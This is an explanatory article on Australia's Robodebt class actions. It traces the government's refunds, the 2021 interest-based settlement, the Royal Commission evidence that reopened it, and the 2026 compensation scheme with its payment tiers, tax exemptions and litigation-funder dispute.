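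The class action sought refunds of the money the government had taken, interest for the time people had gone without it, and compensation for other harm, such as distress. The claims for refunds and interest relied on unjust enrichment, a legal principle that requires someone to give back a gain it would be unjust to keep. The claim for distress relied on negligence, which was harder to prove.

### Six months without refunds

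In its defence of 14 February 2020, the Commonwealth stopped disputing that averaged ATO data gave it no legal basis for a debt, but still denied that it had to return the money. It argued that it had a "juristic reason" to keep some of the money because some people had been overpaid, even though the department had calculated their debts unlawfully.

The Commonwealth argued that, under section 1223 of the Social Security Act, a debt arose when a person received too much benefit, whether or not an official later calculated it properly. If the department had used averaging to demand and collect $3,000 from someone whose payslips would have shown a true overpayment of $1,000, this argument would let the Commonwealth keep the $1,000. The declaration in Amato's case left room for this argument because it invalidated a demand without deciding what she owed.

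The Commonwealth also argued that the applicants had to disprove this defence. If that was right, people would have needed old payslips to show that they owed nothing, as they had under Robodebt.

No court ruled on the defence, because the case settled. When Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he assessed the defence and thought its prospects were poor. He doubted that a court would let the Commonwealth use its coercive powers to take money unlawfully, then keep it to cover a different debt that it had not proved. Refunding the money would not stop the government from pursuing a genuine overpayment through the usual process, which would give the person a chance to challenge it. The Commonwealth had also prepared no evidence of such debts for anyone except the applicants.

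### The refund announcements

On 29 May 2020, Stuart Robert announced that the government would refund everything people had paid towards debts raised wholly or partly through averaging. The government estimated that day that it would refund $721 million on about 470,000 debts. It would also refund any recovery fees and interest it had charged on these debts. Unlike Amato, people would not receive interest for the time the government had held their money.

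On 1 July the government announced that it would start writing to eligible people on 13 July and paying refunds on 27 July. It would reduce averaging-based debts to zero for people who had not paid anything towards them.

On 17 July the Commonwealth made its broader admission, which also covered debts based partly on averaging. It still denied any legal duty to return the money, although refunds were due to start ten days later. The refunds were therefore made under government policy, not a court order. Murphy called the program "a political promise", which a government could later change or withdraw.

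The class action probably explains the timing of the refund announcement, since the government did not need six months to learn that averaging was unlawful. The announcement came a week before mediation, with a trial due later that year. The Commonwealth's concession in Amato's case had already made averaging very difficult to defend, and the class action made it costly to keep the money. Murphy said he could not know why the Commonwealth had changed its position, but thought it reasonable to infer that its prospects in the class action, the mediation and the approaching hearing had all mattered.

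According to the evidence before Murphy, which gave a fuller count than the May 2020 estimates, roughly 433,000 people faced unlawful debts totalling $1.763 billion. About 381,000 of them had paid or lost a total of about $751 million. The other 52,000 or so had paid nothing towards debts of about $268 million. The May figure of 470,000 counted debts, not people, and some people had more than one.

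By the time the class action settled in November 2020, the Commonwealth had refunded about $707.9 million, leaving about $43 million to repay.

### What the 2021 settlement paid for

The parties settled on 16 November 2020, the first day of the trial. Without admitting liability, the Commonwealth agreed to pay $112 million, including the applicants' legal costs, in addition to the refunds. Murphy approved the settlement on 11 June 2021 and allowed $8.4 million for the legal costs up to that point.

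Because the government had already promised to refund the money, most of the case's remaining value was in interest. The court had appointed a barrister, known as a contradictor, to represent the interests of the class, and she valued the interest claims at between $39 million and $194 million. The settlement divided the money using a simple interest formula, so people received more if the government had taken more from them or kept it for longer. These payments, which the government later described as compensation, were calculated as interest and included no separate amount for distress.

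About 394,000 people qualified. After $8.4 million in legal costs, the settlement averaged about $263 each, before the cost of distributing the money. Murphy still considered it very favourable, given the different ways a court might calculate interest and the risks the interest claims faced. He thought the negligence claims were weak because he doubted that the Commonwealth owed these people a duty of care. Even if those claims succeeded, he wrote, they would add little, since they mainly concerned the same losses.

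Public statements about the settlement often combined the different payments. Gordon Legal announced a financial benefit of more than $1.2 billion, which included refunds and cancelled debts that the government had promised months earlier. Murphy did not think this was misleading, because the class action had probably helped bring about those promises. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, a later statement on the second settlement, Attorney-General Rowland said the compensation after the first had comprised "interest and repayments of wrongfully raised debts", but the repayments came from the refund program, not the $112 million.

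The settlement also gave the class a general declaration. A decision that somebody owed a debt was invalid if all four of these conditions applied:

- The person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight.
- The Commonwealth assumed that they had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported.
- It relied solely on ATO data for this assumption, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly amount, and no other evidence to support the assumption.
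- It reached the figure by averaging ATO data from a longer period, as if the person had earned the money at a constant rate.

Amato's debt had all of these features, and the declaration made them the basis of a rule for everyone in the class. It covered only debts based "solely" on averaging, so it was narrower than the refund program, which also covered debts based partly on averaging. But it was more durable than the government's promise, because someone the program missed while they were overseas, for example, could still rely on the declaration after the refunds ended.

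### Why payslip-based debts were different

About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class received no money from the settlement because their debts were based on payslips, bank statements or similar information. Some had sent payslips in response to the first letter, so the department never raised a debt based on averaged income against them. Others had received an averaged debt, but the department later recalculated it from their payslips, and the new debt was at least as large as the amount they had paid.

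A person qualified if the new debt was smaller than the amount they had paid. For example, someone who had paid $2,000 towards an averaged debt, and whose payslips then showed a true overpayment of $1,200, would have received a share based on the extra $800.

The applicants' lawyers argued that even accurate debts based on payslips were "tainted", because the government had obtained the payslips by threatening people with an unlawful debt and should not be able to use them. The Commonwealth called this argument hopeless. It said a decision based on real evidence did not become invalid just because an earlier decision or letter had relied on averaging.

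Murphy thought the argument would probably fail. The reasoning in Amato's case did not help these people much either, because her debt was invalid for lack of evidence and they had supplied the missing evidence themselves. The result was harsh on people who had co-operated, but the applicants' argument would also have cancelled genuine overpayments.

Their lawyers tried to negotiate a payment for them, but the Commonwealth refused. The settlement still took away their right to bring the same claims again, so Murphy let the 680 people who had filed objections leave the class action. The roughly 52,000 people who had never paid anything towards their averaged debts also received no payment, because they had no money to get back and no interest on it. They kept the benefit of the declaration.

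### How the Royal Commission reopened the settlement

In 2020 the applicants alleged that ministers and senior public servants knew Robodebt was unlawful. If they could prove it, they might win exemplary damages, which punish a defendant. But Justice Murphy saw little evidence that anyone knew, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The Royal Commission then published many thousands of documents, including many that the applicants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Beach (2026) described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* how these became the basis for a new claim of misfeasance in public office.

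This claim requires that an official acted without legal power and either knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it, so a mistake about the law is not enough. The official must also have intended the harm, known it was likely, or consciously disregarded the risk, and the conduct must have caused damage. The new claim concerned five senior officials in the two departments responsible for Robodebt.

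The 2021 settlement was an obstacle to further claims because class members had given up claims arising from the same subject matter. In September 2024 two of them, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement's approval, more than three years late. They argued that Murphy would not have approved $112 million if he had seen the new evidence, because the class might have won far more at trial.

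The court set aside four days in August 2025 for the appeal, but the parties agreed to settle at a mediation on 2 and 3 July, so no court decided whether any of the five officials had committed misfeasance. Beach wrote that the claim was "not easily made out" but thought it was stronger from 2017, when Robodebt's problems were apparent. If the officials had committed the wrong, he saw little difficulty in holding the Commonwealth liable for it.

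On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the orders approving the first settlement, allowed the applicants to add the misfeasance claim, and approved the new settlement. He did not set aside the 2021 declaration, which was in a separate order. People kept the money they had received from the first settlement.

### The 2026 settlement

The Commonwealth agreed to pay up to $548.5 million. This consists of up to $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs, and up to $60 million to run the payment scheme. Any compensation money left over goes back to the Commonwealth.

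Unlike the first settlement, this one pays for harm as well as the loss of money. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. Their options depend on what happened to their debt:

| Person's situation | 2021 settlement | 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Paid some or all of an averaged debt | Share based on interest | $1,750, or individual assessment |
| Paid more than the debt Centrelink later calculated without averaging | Share based on interest | $1,750, or individual assessment |
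| Had an averaged debt but paid nothing | No payment | $1,000 if they show a loss, or individual assessment |
| Paid no more than the debt Centrelink later calculated without averaging | No payment | $1,000 if they show a loss, or individual assessment |
| Never had an averaged debt, only one based on information they supplied | No payment | No payment |
| Was close to somebody whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and developed a psychiatric illness as a result | Not part of the case | Individual assessment only |

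Beach described the first group's debts as based "wholly" on averaging, while the equivalent group in 2021 also included people with debts based partly on averaging.

People who receive the $1,750 payment do not have to prove harm, because the government took money from them unlawfully and Beach thought this alone had very likely caused them some stress and inconvenience. People in the $1,000 groups must satisfy Gordon Legal, which runs the scheme, that the debt caused them economic loss or another harm the scheme covers.

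An individual assessment takes longer but can pay much more. It covers further economic loss, up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, and up to $20,000 for certain other non-economic harm. It can also include interest and aggravated damages, which have no cap. If the assessed claims exceed the available money, everyone with an individual assessment receives the same percentage of their assessed amount. The evidence before Beach suggested that the fund would cover close to 100 per cent of these claims.

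People had to register for the new settlement, which they had not needed to do in 2021. When Beach approved it, about 116,000 had registered, a rate of roughly 34 per cent. One objection was that vulnerable people might not realise they had to act. Beach accepted that some might have struggled with the process, but considered registration appropriate for a more complex scheme and admitted late applicants. AAP News later put the number of people sharing the money at about 125,000.

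SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the $1.763 billion in withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so it appears to include money the government had demanded but never collected. The refunds and settlements alone come to about $1.4 billion, if the Commonwealth pays the full amount available under the second settlement.

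### Payments, tax and the funder's appeal

At the approval hearing, fixed payments were projected to reach everyone who chose them by February 2027, and individual payments to be complete by the end of July 2028. By 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave slightly later dates, with fixed payments expected between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028.

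Parliament also had to stop other government rules from reducing the payments. Compensation can count as income when Centrelink calculates a benefit, and some government schemes can recover part of it. The Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill, named after Nathan Knox, exempts the settlement payments from social security and veterans' income tests and from certain recovery rules. It passed on 17 September 2026 and received royal assent the next day, according to the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

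The income tax exemption is separate. The government planned to legislate for it before the end of the 2026–27 financial year, according to *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, a Department of Social Services statement issued before the bill. Services Australia already tells recipients that they will not have to pay tax on the money. They also do not have to report it as income, but they must still report changes in their bank balances and other assets, which can affect their benefits.

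The remaining dispute is over how much of the compensation fund should go to Omni Bridgeway, which financed the challenge to the first settlement. It asked for $71.25 million, or 15 per cent of the fund. Beach accepted that the case might not have gone ahead without its money, but thought that return was too high for the risk it had taken. The company had at first committed to only the first stage of the litigation, and much of its spending came after the successful mediation. He allowed $35 million, a little over five times what it had spent on legal fees and insurance.

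Caulfield (2026) reported in Lawyerly in late August that Omni Bridgeway is challenging that decision. If it wins the full amount, another $36.25 million will come out of the compensation fund. The applicants' lawyers calculated that the fund could still cover every fixed payment even then, so any reduction would fall on people who chose an individual assessment. The lawyers expected that reduction to be modest.
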